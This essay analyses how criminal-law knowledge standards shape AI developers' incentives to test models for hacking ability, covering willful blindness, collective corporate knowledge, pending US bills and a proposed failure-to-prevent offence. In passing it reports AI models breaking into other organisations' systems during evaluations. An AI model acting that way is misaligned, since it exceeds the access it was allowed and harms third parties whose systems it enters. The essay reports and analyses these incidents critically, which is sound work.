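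Now suppose that the developer starts testing, gets a worrying early result and cancels the remaining tests. This scenario is the most likely to count as choosing not to know. The early result is evidence of what the developer believed, and the cancellation is an act, like changing one's route to work. The developer might still have a defence if the result was weak. If the model succeeded on one easy task out of 20, that might reveal a substantial risk without making it highly probable that the model had the capability, and the developer would then be reckless at most. The developer could also show that it cancelled for another reason, for example because it had already decided not to release the model or because an outside group was running a better test.

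An early result can also be so strong that prosecutors don't need to prove willful blindness. If the model has already broken into several realistic systems, the developer knows that it can hack. Judges shouldn't give the ostrich instruction on willful blindness when the evidence points only to actual knowledge, but they may give it when a jury could reasonably find either. Prosecutors would therefore probably argue that the developer either knew or deliberately avoided knowing. They would also have to connect the people who saw the result with whoever cancelled the test.

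The third scenario is a test narrowed on legal advice so that it can't find the problem. For instance, the developer might give the model no hacking tools and only one attempt at each task. This would probably count if prosecutors could prove why the developer did it. Pentalpha's lawyer couldn't find the patent because his client had withheld what he needed, and Musselman put her question to people who had an interest in the answer. Such a test is a similar enquiry. Designing it takes more deliberate effort than not testing at all, so it fits the Supreme Court's second requirement better.

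But it is harder to prove. The advice would normally be privileged, and lawyers can have good reasons to narrow a test, such as avoiding illegal access to someone else's computers. The developer could also argue that its executives honestly thought the model had passed a fair test. If so, they didn't believe it was very probably able to hack, and the rule doesn't apply. The more technical the flaw in the test, the more plausible this argument is for executives, though it is less plausible for the engineers who designed the test.

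### Is deliberate ignorance as bad as knowledge?

Some critics object that willful blindness, however blameworthy, isn't knowledge. Someone can believe that a fact is highly probable and still conclude that it isn't true. In his 2011 dissent, Kennedy argued that judges shouldn't stretch a statute by analogy. He cited a 1994 article by Douglas Husak and Craig Callender on the "equal culpability" reasoning and the principle of legality, the idea that people should be punished only for what the law already forbids.

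Browning answered that this argument assumes its conclusion, since the dispute is about what "knowingly" means. Courts had long read the word to include deliberate ignorance, and legislators presumably knew that when they used it. This reasoning works well for old statutes. For a new AI offence, legislators could remove the doubt by including deliberate avoidance in the definition.

A moral objection is that blame may depend on why someone stays ignorant. Kennedy, citing articles by David Luban ("Contrived Ignorance") and Deborah Hellman, asked whether a defence lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying on the witness stand is as guilty as one who knowingly arranges the lie. Many people would say no, since the lawyer may be trying to give the client a proper defence.

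A developer that avoids a test so that it can release a model and deny knowledge has no comparable excuse. It may even be more blameworthy than Jewell. Looking in the compartment would have told Jewell what he was carrying, but testing a model can often help the developer make it safer for everyone else. Still, a developer could have a good reason not to test. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, and a developer might refuse to run a similar one because it couldn't contain the model. But that would be a poor reason to release the model untested.

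In a 1990 article, Ira Robbins raised a more practical worry about the ostrich instruction, that it may lead jurors to convict people who were merely careless, even when the crime requires knowledge. Posner, who cited the article as the source of the most powerful criticism of the instruction, replied that ostriches, at least in popular belief, "are not merely careless birds", because they bury their heads on purpose. Courts can limit the problem by telling jurors plainly that carelessness isn't enough. The judge told Musselman's jury that it couldn't find knowledge merely because she had failed to make an effort to discover the truth. Appeals courts also reverse convictions when there is no evidence of avoidance, as they did for the scrap-metal company and the electrical contractor.

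These safeguards keep careless companies from being convicted as if they had known of a danger, which is fair. They also protect companies that deliberately avoid learning about a danger but leave no evidence of their motive.

### How much of the incentive is left?

In the worked example, the AI model had a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the developer would test only if *q* was above 0.5. The Supreme Court didn't put a number on "high probability", but 10% is surely too low. If the developer honestly believes the chance is 10%, *q* should be close to zero even if it avoids the test deliberately. If it believes the chance is 80%, testing is in its interest once *q* exceeds about 0.28, and a court might well find willful blindness if the developer has also cancelled or rigged a test.

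The doctrine therefore gives companies some reason to investigate dangers that they already think are very likely, and almost no reason to investigate those that are merely possible. This gap matters mainly where the law requires knowledge, because a developer aware of a 10% chance of danger might be guilty of an offence that requires only recklessness, even if it never ran a test.

A company that understood the case law might also decide not to run small preliminary tests. Cancelling a test after a bad early result is the riskiest of the three choices, and a company with no early results avoids that risk. Prosecutors would also find it harder to show that anyone there believed the danger was highly probable.

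## Can a company know what no single employee knew?

In some American courts, a company can know what no single employee knew, but mostly for crimes whose only mental requirement is knowledge. English law generally requires one guilty person near the top of the company.

Even willful blindness requires a person who strongly suspected the truth. A large company may have no such person, because each employee has only part of the information. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) describes an employee who certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest, while a colleague knows about a conflict but not about the certificate. The company has made a false statement, but neither employee has lied. Federal law normally requires at least one guilty employee, so the company may have committed no crime.

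Companies divide information for many innocent reasons. People specialise, and an AI developer may restrict access to hacking results so that they don't help attackers. This can have consequences that nobody intended. At General Motors, some engineers knew that a faulty ignition switch could shut off a car but didn't realise that this would also disable its airbags. But a company could also divide information so that nobody learns too much, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference.

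### The bank and the split withdrawals

Under the theory of collective knowledge, a company knows the sum of what its employees know separately. The theory is usually credited to *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), a decision by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston.

Banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000 within 15 days, and a willful failure to do so was a crime. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than $10,000 in cash from one branch of the Bank of New England by giving a single teller two to four cheques, each made out to cash for less than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. It argued that several small cheques didn't add up to one large transaction. The court disagreed because the teller had handed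 over the cash in one bundle each time.

Prosecutors charged McDonough, the bank and two former head tellers. The judge threw out a conspiracy charge, and the jury acquitted all three individuals of the remaining charges. It convicted only the bank, on 31 counts.

The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that this would let a jury convict a company merely for having poor internal communications. The First Circuit replied that companies "compartmentalize knowledge" by dividing their operations into small parts, and that a company can't plead innocence just because no single employee put the pieces together. The court thought the bank's size and structure made the instruction necessary.

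But the crime required willfulness as well as knowledge. The judge told jurors they could find willfulness if an employee had willfully failed to file a report or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations. To assess indifference, she told them to consider how the bank trained its staff, checked their compliance and responded to warnings.

### What did the verdict rest on?

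Lawyers disagree about how much the outcome of this case depended on collective knowledge. According to one witness, a head teller knew that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file a report because he was "a good customer". Nyquist and colleagues conclude that the First Circuit seemingly relied on her willfulness, so the ordinary rule, which requires only one guilty employee, would have been enough.

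That explains some of the verdict, but the jury acquitted the head teller, and the testimony about a deliberate omission concerned one of the 31 occasions. Flagrant indifference explains the rest better. Staff thought McDonough might be a bookmaker and suspected he was avoiding the reporting rules, and the bank had told branch managers in an internal memo to report multiple transactions that totalled more than $10,000 in a day. The First Circuit said the jury could have found flagrant indifference in the staff's failure even to ask whether the withdrawals were reportable.

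The bank was guilty either because one person had a guilty mind or because the bank as a whole ignored many warnings. On either reading, its employees' scattered knowledge alone did not make it guilty.

### Where courts have drawn the line

In *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the D.C. Circuit rejected the use of collective knowledge in a civil case. SAIC, an engineering company, had advised the US nuclear regulator on recycling radioactive materials while also working for companies with an interest in the subject. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who knowingly submit false claims for government money. The trial judge had told jurors to treat the employees' knowledge as one "collective pool of information", and they found SAIC liable, leading to a judgment of about $6.5 million.

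The appeals court ordered a new trial because, under the jury instruction on collective knowledge, SAIC could have lost even if no employee knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. The court also thought collective knowledge was unnecessary, because the Act already counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge. If a contractor's structure prevented it from learning that its claims were false, the government could use that structure as evidence of either one. This approach distinguishes companies that block communication between departments from companies whose staff make honest mistakes.

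The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America, Inc.* (2010) concerned a manslaughter charge. Julia McCauley, a nursing home resident with dementia, was supposed to wear a bracelet that locked the front doors when she came near them. An administrative employee misunderstood an instruction to tidy the residents' records and deleted the order for the bracelet. Some nurses knew McCauley needed it, and others knew she tried to leave. A substitute nurse, who knew neither, saw no order and didn't check. McCauley left the building in her wheelchair, fell down the front steps and died.

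Prosecutors charged none of the employees and tried to convict the company by adding up what its employees had known and done. The court refused because manslaughter required recklessness, and the employees had been negligent at worst. The judges called it illogical to combine several people's negligence into a company's recklessness. They said the Bank of New England case was different because it concerned a regulatory offence whose mental element was essentially just knowledge.

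Because of that distinction, Massachusetts courts still accept the collective knowledge theory in some cases. The law firm Goodwin's *Massachusetts Court Upholds Collective Knowledge and Veil Piercing* (2011) reports that the state's Appeals Court upheld the theory in another case that year and spent much of its analysis distinguishing Life Care. The theory can apply when legislators created the crime and the crime requires only knowledge. In *Commonwealth v. Martins Maintenance, Inc* (2022), the Massachusetts Appeals Court applied it to a cleaning company whose janitor had allegedly forced two immigrant women to do his work. Supervisors had met the women on site, and company records showed the janitor clocking in at two places at once. The court found too little evidence to hold the company liable for the janitor's own crime, but it reinstated the charge that the company had knowingly profited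 from forced labour. The ruling allowed that charge to go ahead but was not a conviction.

The Massachusetts rule would suit an offence of releasing an AI model while knowing that it can hack, but not one based on recklessness, although recklessness is normally easier to prove. A legislature that tried to make convictions easier by requiring only recklessness could therefore make it harder to convict a company whose employees each knew only part of the facts.

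### The San Bruno explosion

In September 2010 a gas pipeline belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people and injuring 58. The U.S. Attorney's Office's indictment, *United States of America v. Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2014), named only the company. One charge was that PG&E had failed to gather and integrate the data it needed to identify threats to a pipeline. Regulations required PG&E to combine this information, so leaving it scattered could be a crime if the company did so knowingly and willfully.

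Prosecutors had told the grand jury that it could base charges on the actions of all PG&E's employees, without finding one guilty individual. PG&E asked the judge to dismiss the indictment, arguing that no court had ever combined the intent of several employees in this way. The judge refused, saying that prosecutors hadn't asked the grand jury to add up innocent pieces of information, and that it could consider whether employees had together known of a duty and disregarded it. Nyquist and colleagues point out that judges rarely dismiss an indictment over mistakes before a grand jury, so his ruling is weak support for the theory.

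The trial evidence included more than separate facts that seemed innocent on their own. Prosecutors showed jurors an email in which an engineer warned of "a ton of errors" in the company's database for three pipelines, including the one that exploded 18 months later, according to Courthouse News' *PG&E Knew Pipeline Data Was Flawed, Feds Say*. In August 2016 the jury convicted PG&E on five of 11 pipeline safety counts and of obstructing the federal investigation into the explosion.

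Solow's *What Does A Corporation Have to "Know" To Be Criminally Prosecuted?* called the PG&E verdict the first in decades to convict a company of a knowing and willful crime on a theory of collective intent. Solow, a defence lawyer who once led the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, said the judge had let jurors combine employees' knowledge and find willfulness from the company's legal duty. But Nyquist and colleagues, who also write for a firm that defends companies, cite the final jury instruction, which required a particular employee to have acted willfully. Their account is probably the better one because it relies on the text of the instruction. If they are right, the jury could combine employees' knowledge but not their intent.

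PG&E's penalty was small. Shortly before the verdict, prosecutors cut the maximum fine from $562 million to $6 million without explanation, according to Courthouse News' *PG&E Guilty on Charges Stemming From 2010 Blast*. In January 2017 the judge fined the company $3 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judgment in a Criminal Case* (2017) also required 10,000 hours of community service, at least 2,000 of them by senior staff. PG&E had to spend up to another $3 million on advertisements about its crimes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

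Prosecutors now seem less interested in building cases by combining what different employees knew. In December 2025 two senior Justice Department officials said that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they could also charge an individual, and one of them spoke against holding companies liable for diffuse knowledge. Nyquist and colleagues warn that the department could still treat deliberate separation of information as evidence of guilt. Solow similarly argued in 2016 that an employee who divides up information so that the company can deny knowing something is willfully blind, and that prosecutors can charge the company on that basis without combining employees' knowledge.

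### England and Australia

English judges have traditionally treated only a few people at the top as the company's "directing mind and will". In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the cheap packets and put full-price ones on the shelf. The store manager should have noticed. Tesco could escape conviction if it had taken proper precautions and the fault lay with "another person". The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the manager was "another person" because the law did not treat him as the company, even though he worked for it.

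This approach, which lawyers call the identification doctrine, favours companies with many layers of management. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 widened it for economic crimes such as fraud and bribery. A company is now guilty if a senior manager commits one of these crimes while acting within his or her actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in deciding how all or a substantial part of the company's activities are run, or in running them. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, extends this test to all crimes. Without that extension, the test would not cover an offence of releasing a dangerous AI model. Even with it, prosecutors must find one senior manager who committed the whole offence.

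Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, prosecutors can also attribute knowledge to a company by proving that it had a "corporate culture" that encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, or that it failed to maintain a culture requiring compliance. Culture includes policies, practices and attitudes in the whole company or in the part where the offence took place. For offences of negligence, the Code expressly lets a court combine the conduct of any number of employees, as the Massachusetts prosecutors had hoped to do for manslaughter. Prosecutors have rarely used the culture provisions, so it is hard to say how courts would apply them to a technical failure.

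### Three teams with one piece each

In the earlier hypothetical, it is a crime to release an AI model without reasonable safeguards while knowing that it can hack. A company's testing team finds that its model can hack if allowed to run code on a networked computer, but assumes that customers will get only a chat window. The product team knows that the customers' version will run code, but hasn't seen the test results. An executive who knows neither fact postpones the safeguards and approves the release.

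If one employee knows that a model can hack and another knows that the company is releasing it without safeguards, the company would probably be acquitted under the ordinary federal rule, because neither employee knows both facts. A court that combined their knowledge could convict the company of an offence that requires only knowledge. If legislators added the word "willfully" to the offence, prosecutors would also have to prove that an employee acted willfully or that the company was flagrantly indifferent, for example by having no procedure for passing test results to product teams.

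Now suppose the head of testing finds out what customers will get, realises that the product can hack, and doesn't tell the executive. Federal prosecutors would argue that the company knew because she did. The company's lawyers would reply that she didn't release anything, and that the guilty employee must be someone who took part in the crime. The Massachusetts court's wording in Life Care helps the company, while the D.C. Circuit's reasoning seems to help the prosecutors. If she signed off on the release, the prosecutors should win.

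| Rule | Nobody has the whole picture | Only the head of testing has it |
|---|---|---|
| One guilty employee (usual US federal rule) | Probably not guilty | Guilty if she took part in the release, otherwise unclear |
| Collective knowledge | Guilty if the offence requires only knowledge | Guilty |
| English directing mind | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| English senior manager | Not guilty | Guilty only if she counts as a senior manager and committed the offence herself |
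| Australian corporate culture | Depends on the company's practices | Depends on the company's practices |

The directing mind rule gives companies the clearest incentive to keep safety findings from decision-makers, because it protects the company from liability however many junior staff know. The senior manager test creates a similar incentive, but the company has to keep more people uninformed. The usual American rule gives less protection, since one well-informed employee may be enough to make the company liable. Under the Australian provision, a habit of keeping bad results from executives could itself be evidence against the company.

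Collective knowledge removes most of the advantage of separating employees who know different things, but it can also discourage testing. In the earlier example of a commercially useful test, burying a bad result paid when prosecutors had a 10% chance of proving what the developer knew. Suppose collective knowledge raises that chance to 50%. Burying the result now costs the developer $7 million, honest testing costs $2 million, and not testing costs nothing, so the developer stops testing. Even a slightly greater than 10% chance that a court would treat the untested developer as willfully blind would make honest testing cheaper than not testing. But that chance is close to zero when the developer honestly thinks the danger is unlikely.

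A legal duty to test and to combine the results, like the one PG&E broke, would weaken this incentive, because not looking would be a violation too. An offence of failing to prevent harm goes further, since it doesn't depend on what anyone in the company knew.

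## Which AI offences turn on what the developer knew, and would dropping that condition help?

Most of the AI offences proposed in Congress depend on what a company knew or which risks it ignored. Dropping that condition would remove most of the legal advantage of not knowing about a danger. The two sides would then argue in court over whether the company's precautions were reasonable, and a company might try to win that argument with tests designed to look good.

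### The proposals in Congress

According to MeriTalk, Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would make a developer criminally and civilly liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. An operator, the person or company running an agent, would be liable if it knowingly ran one that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. Every operator knows that it is running an agent, so most cases would depend on recklessness. Software has no state of mind in law, so the recklessness presumably has to be the operator's. An operator would then have a better defence if it never found out what its agent could do, much as a developer would.

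The words "had reason to know" may be a late addition. According to MeriTalk, when Hawley outlined his plan in September 2026, he proposed letting prosecutors charge companies that know their agents are capable of criminal conduct and don't create reasonable safeguards. A company could have avoided liability under that version by never testing its agents, unless a court found it willfully blind.

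Hawley and a bipartisan group of senators introduced the GUARD Act, a bill on chatbots and minors, in October 2025. Both versions of the bill, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), would punish a company that acts "knowing or with reckless disregard for" certain facts about its chatbot. For the original offence on sexual content, the company had to know or recklessly disregard that the chatbot "poses a risk" of inducing minors to engage in or describe sexually explicit conduct, and few companies could plausibly deny knowing of some risk.

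The Senate Judiciary Committee narrowed this offence to require proof that the company knew or recklessly disregarded that the chatbot actually engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or shows them sexually explicit material. A second offence covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors into suicide, self-harm or violence. The committee raised the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 per offence. Neither version includes a prison term.

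The narrower wording makes ignorance more useful. A company that reviews minors' conversations with its chatbot may find the evidence prosecutors need, while a company that doesn't can say it never knew. The recklessness standard limits this advantage, because a company that is aware of a substantial risk and carries on can still be guilty. The bill also requires companies that offer AI companions (chatbots that simulate a relationship with the user) to verify users' ages, so those companies couldn't claim not to know which users were minors. But the offences also apply to other public chatbots, and the committee's version doesn't require the companies behind those to verify ages.

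Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader bill in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules. People who violate or try to violate these prohibitions would face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

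The summary doesn't specify a mental element. If the bill doesn't either, courts would probably require that the defendant knew the facts that make the conduct wrongful, as Foster found they usually do. One of those facts would be that the system counts as superintelligent. Under one part of the definition, it counts if its abilities match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it so that they did. A developer that had never measured those abilities might have a defence.

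Ignorance would be less useful as a defence to another part of the bill. After the pause, developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A company always knows whether it has approval, although it might dispute whether its system was advanced enough to need it. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would impose criminal penalties on AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). People can hardly do either without knowing it.

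| Proposed offence | State of mind | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act, developers | Knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack | Announced 1 October 2026, pending |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, operators | Knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage | Announced 1 October 2026, pending |
| GUARD Act | Knew or recklessly disregarded what the chatbot does to minors | Sent by committee to the full Senate, 11 May 2026 |
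| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not specified in the sponsors' summary | Introduced September 2026, pending |
| Khanna's planned bill | Not yet clear | Planned for the next Congress |

Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) expects them to have difficulty passing AI legislation, partly because President Trump objects to anything that could hinder the industry. Hawley's party is divided too. When he presented his plan to a Senate subcommittee, most of his Republican colleagues stressed the need to compete with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

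### What "reason to know" means

To decide whether a company had reason to know a fact, a court first establishes what information the company had. It then asks whether a reasonable person with that information and the company's expertise would have concluded that the fact was true. If so, the company had reason to know it, even if nobody there drew that conclusion.

Suppose a developer's last AI model broke into 12 of 20 test systems. The developer's new model is larger and writes better code, but nobody has tested whether it can hack. A competent engineer would conclude that it very probably can, so the developer has reason to know. But if no earlier model has shown a particular danger, the developer may have no information from which anyone would infer it.

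American civil law distinguishes "reason to know" from "should know". According to the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on civil wrongs, a person who "should know" a fact may have a duty to find it out. "Reason to know" implies no such duty and depends on the information the person already has.

Product liability law goes further than "reason to know". In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against manufacturers of asbestos insulation. Clarence Borel had installed such insulation for more than 30 years and developed asbestosis and a fatal cancer. The court held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert, which required them to keep up with scientific research and test their own products. There was evidence that none of them had tested how its products affected the workers who used them. Under this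 rule, a manufacturer cannot excuse itself by saying it did not know of a danger that reasonable testing would have revealed.

*Borel* was a civil case about compensation, and it isn't clear that a court would apply its rule to a crime. Hawley says AI agents are products, which might encourage a judge to borrow from product liability law. But courts usually resolve real doubts about the meaning of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and the ordinary meaning of "reason to know" doesn't include a duty to test. Legislators who want such a duty could write it into the bill, for example by covering developers that would have discovered the capability through reasonable testing.

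### How much of the incentive is left?

In the worked example, where the AI model had a 10% chance of being dangerous, the developer tested only if a court was more than 50% likely to treat its ignorance as knowledge. Under this wording, the same 50% threshold applies to the chance that a court finds that a developer that had not tested its model had reason to know.

On the narrower reading, that probability is low. Nobody would conclude from a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, so a developer that honestly estimated the risk would probably escape conviction. If a court applied the *Borel* rule and thought a reasonable developer would have run a $5 million test, the probability would be close to 100%, because the test would have revealed the danger. The developer would then have a clear reason to test.

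A company's own test results, even weak ones, make "reason to know" easier to prove because the company plainly had that information. A developer that stops testing after its model succeeds on one easy task out of 20 probably isn't willfully blind, but a prosecutor could argue that any competent engineer would have seen that the model had some hacking ability. Small preliminary tests are therefore riskier for a company under "reason to know" than under a rule that requires actual knowledge.

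"Reason to know" also makes it riskier not to test, because prosecutors can use information from outside the company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems. A rival with a similar model could hardly claim not to know that its own could hack. It could much more easily claim ignorance of a danger that nobody has demonstrated or published research on. So the wording discourages ignorance of widely known dangers more than of new ones, where the public most needs testing.

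Ignorance could also help a developer show that its safeguards were reasonable, because how much protection a model needs depends partly on how dangerous it seems. A developer that has never measured its model's hacking ability can argue that modest safeguards were enough for the danger it knew about. Prosecutors would reply that no safeguards are reasonable if the developer hasn't measured the danger, and a jury might well agree, but the bill as reported doesn't settle the question.

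### Convicting executives who didn't know

The food and drug law's exception to the requirement of personal knowledge rests on two Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Court upheld the conviction of the president of a drug repackaging company that had shipped mislabelled and substandard products. Prosecutors hadn't proved that he knew about the shipments, and the jury couldn't agree on whether the company was guilty.

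*United States v. Park* (1975) concerned John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Government inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore food warehouse, and found them again a few months later. Park said he had left the matter to subordinates he trusted. The jury convicted him and the judge fined him $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, saying that the food and drug laws require executives to look for violations, correct them, and take measures to prevent them.

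Under this rule, executives gain much less from avoiding bad news. Slabe (2026) notes in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that officers have a defence if they were powerless to prevent the violation. An executive might therefore gain by having no authority over safety, but someone in the company usually has to have it.

Park could be guilty without knowing about the rodents in Baltimore, but an earlier warning from inspectors about rodents in an Acme warehouse in Philadelphia helped to defeat his excuse. The prosecution used the warning to show that he couldn't reasonably rely on the people in charge of sanitation, and the Supreme Court approved this use of it.

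The food and drug cases are a limited model for AI. Slabe points out that the Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to public-welfare offences and regulatory crimes with modest penalties. A judge would be far less willing to apply strict liability to a crime with a 20-year sentence. Congress could use it for lesser offences by executives, such as missing a deadline for reporting an incident.

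### Failing to prevent a crime

A failure-to-prevent offence applies to the organisation instead of its executives. Section 199 of Britain's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, in force since September 2025, created one for large organisations. Prosecutors must prove that an employee, agent or other associated person committed fraud intending to benefit the organisation. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Britain already had similar offences of failing to prevent bribery and tax evasion.

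Only the fraudster needs to have a guilty mind. The organisation can be liable even if the fraud happened far below senior management, or if its directors never asked how sales staff were meeting their targets. Under the directing mind rule, either fact would normally have protected it.

American law has a partial equivalent in banking. It is a federal crime for a bank to willfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, and TD Bank pleaded guilty over such a failure in 2024. Prosecutors must prove that the failure was willful, but they need not prove that the bank knew about particular suspicious transactions, so a bank gains much less by not noticing what its customers are doing.

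### An AI version

An article by Slabe, a former policy adviser in Australia who led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences there, proposes an AI offence based on section 199. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by law, and that the company had developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include use inside the company, so the offence could apply to harm that a model causes during testing. The company would escape conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent its system from causing, assisting or encouraging such harm.

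Slabe calls this "a negligence offense with the onus of persuasion reversed". The prosecution would not have to show that the AI system or anyone at the company intended harm, or that the company knew what the model could do. Roll Call reported that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, saw intent as an obstacle and told Hawley's subcommittee that hacking laws assume a human perpetrator. He favoured strict liability for AI developers.

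One of two alternatives Slabe considers comes from the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, who would treat an AI system under a company's control much like an employee, so that its conduct counts as the company's. Slabe objects that a company's guilt would then not depend on how good its safeguards were. Courts would also have to infer a state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, which may be hard to prove.

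The other alternative is criminal liability with no defence. Slabe thinks that convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction expresses, and might deter useful work. Slabe seems to find damages without proof of fault more acceptable, and is sympathetic to Gabriel Weil's argument that AI developers should owe them as the keepers of wild animals do.

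### Why the defence rewards records

To prove an offence that requires knowledge, the prosecution needs the company's records. Under Slabe's offence, the company needs them too, because it would want to show a court what it tested and how rigorously, what it found, which safeguards it added and who decided that they were sufficient. A developer that had done no testing could say only that it had seen no reason to worry.

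In the earlier case of imperfect safeguards, a developer that tests spends $10 million on average, and its model still causes $5 million of expected harm. If courts accept its defence 80% of the time, it expects to pay for a fifth of that harm, or $1 million, for a total of $11 million. Not testing costs $20 million if courts never accept the defence from a developer that didn't test. If they accept it 30% of the time, not testing costs $14 million, so the developer still tests.

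Strict liability would give the developer less reason to test than a defence available only to careful developers. Testing would save it only $5 million, compared with $9 million under such a defence. Keeping good records would not help it in court either, because evidence of care could not prevent a conviction. A rule with a defence can therefore be better for safety than one without, if courts can tell serious precautions from superficial ones.

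That condition is hard to meet. With these figures, the developer stops testing seriously if courts would accept its defence more than 45% of the time without serious testing. A cheap evaluation that looks thorough and a well-written policy might be enough. Companies would then keep more records, but those records might contain little information about the danger.

### Objections to dropping the knowledge condition

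Some people think it is unfair to convict a company for something that nobody there intended or knew about. Slabe's offence would at least make the company answer for its own precautions, rather than infer criminal intent from an agent's act, which the panel covered by Keith warned against. But the accused would have to prove its innocence on the central question. A careful small developer with poor records could be convicted, while a careless company with a large compliance department might not be. Slabe replies that the burden belongs with the company because it has the evidence. This is fairly persuasive for a large company facing a fine, but much less so for an individual facing prison.

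"Reasonable" is also vague. A company preventing fraud can follow government guidance and established accounting practice, but AI developers have no similar consensus about how much testing is enough. Slabe says that "a responsible lab that takes safety sufficiently seriously would have little to worry about", but that may be too optimistic. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding for the unsealed test environments that let its models break into other organisations' systems, and a jury could see that as an honest error or as proof of inadequate precautions. Developers gain less by testing when they can't predict the verdict. If courts accepted a careful developer's defence only 30% of the time, testing would cost it $13.5 million, almost as much as the $14 million it would pay for not testing. Official standards would help, but a company might do only the testing they required.

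Records could still hurt the company. Test reports that support the defence may sit in the same files as an email exchange in which an engineer asks for stronger safeguards and a manager refuses. Prosecutors would use the exchange to argue that the company knew its precautions were inadequate. The company would therefore have a reason to record its safety work but leave out the disagreements. This is still better than having a reason not to do the work at all, since the company needs records of that work to build its defence.

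Even without a knowledge condition, a developer could benefit from not knowing what its model had done. Prosecutors would have to prove that the developer's AI system caused the harm, and they might need the developer's own logs to do so. According to Slabe, Anthropic noticed three intrusions by its models only when it reviewed its own evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. If Slabe's offence existed, a developer that did a similar review might discover a crime that nobody else would have traced to it. A developer that kept few logs would be harder to convict, although it would also struggle to show that it had been careful. Slabe doesn't discuss this problem. One remedy would be to reduce the penalty for companies that find and report such harm themselves. In Arlen's analysis, lower fines for companies that monitor their staff make monitoring worthwhile in the same way.

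## What did carmakers learn about writing down danger?

Carmakers learned that a plaintiff's lawyer might read their engineers' words to a jury. At General Motors (GM), trainers gave engineers a list of words not to write, and some employees stopped taking notes at safety meetings. Carmakers mainly feared civil lawsuits and the road safety regulator, since they were seldom prosecuted. The caution may have delayed the consequences for GM, but it probably made a deadly fault harder to recognise. Prosecutors eventually charged the company with concealing that fault.

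### The switch

In 2002 a GM engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, approved an ignition switch that he knew was weaker than GM's specification. He signed an email to the supplier as "tired of the switch from hell", according to CBS News. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags lost power, so they might not inflate in a crash.

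GM fitted the switch to the Saturn Ion and then to the Chevrolet Cobalt, which went on sale in 2004. Drivers soon complained of stalling. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) gives the fullest account of GM's response. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, led the investigation behind the report, which GM had commissioned. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents, as he told senators in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014).

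GM's engineers knew about the stalls from the beginning but thought they weren't dangerous, because a driver could still wrestle the car to the side of the road. Joseph Taylor, a quality manager, still considered stalling a matter of convenience after a Cobalt stalled while he was driving it, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. The engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 didn't realise that turning the key also disabled the airbags.

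In February 2005 GM told its dealers in a notice that the stalls were caused by the switch's low torque (its resistance to turning), and asked them to advise customers to take unessential items off their key rings. GM didn't write to customers directly. In March engineers presented a committee with two "Best Solutions", neither of which changed the switch. The committees believed that safety wasn't at stake, so they debated whether any repair was worth its cost.

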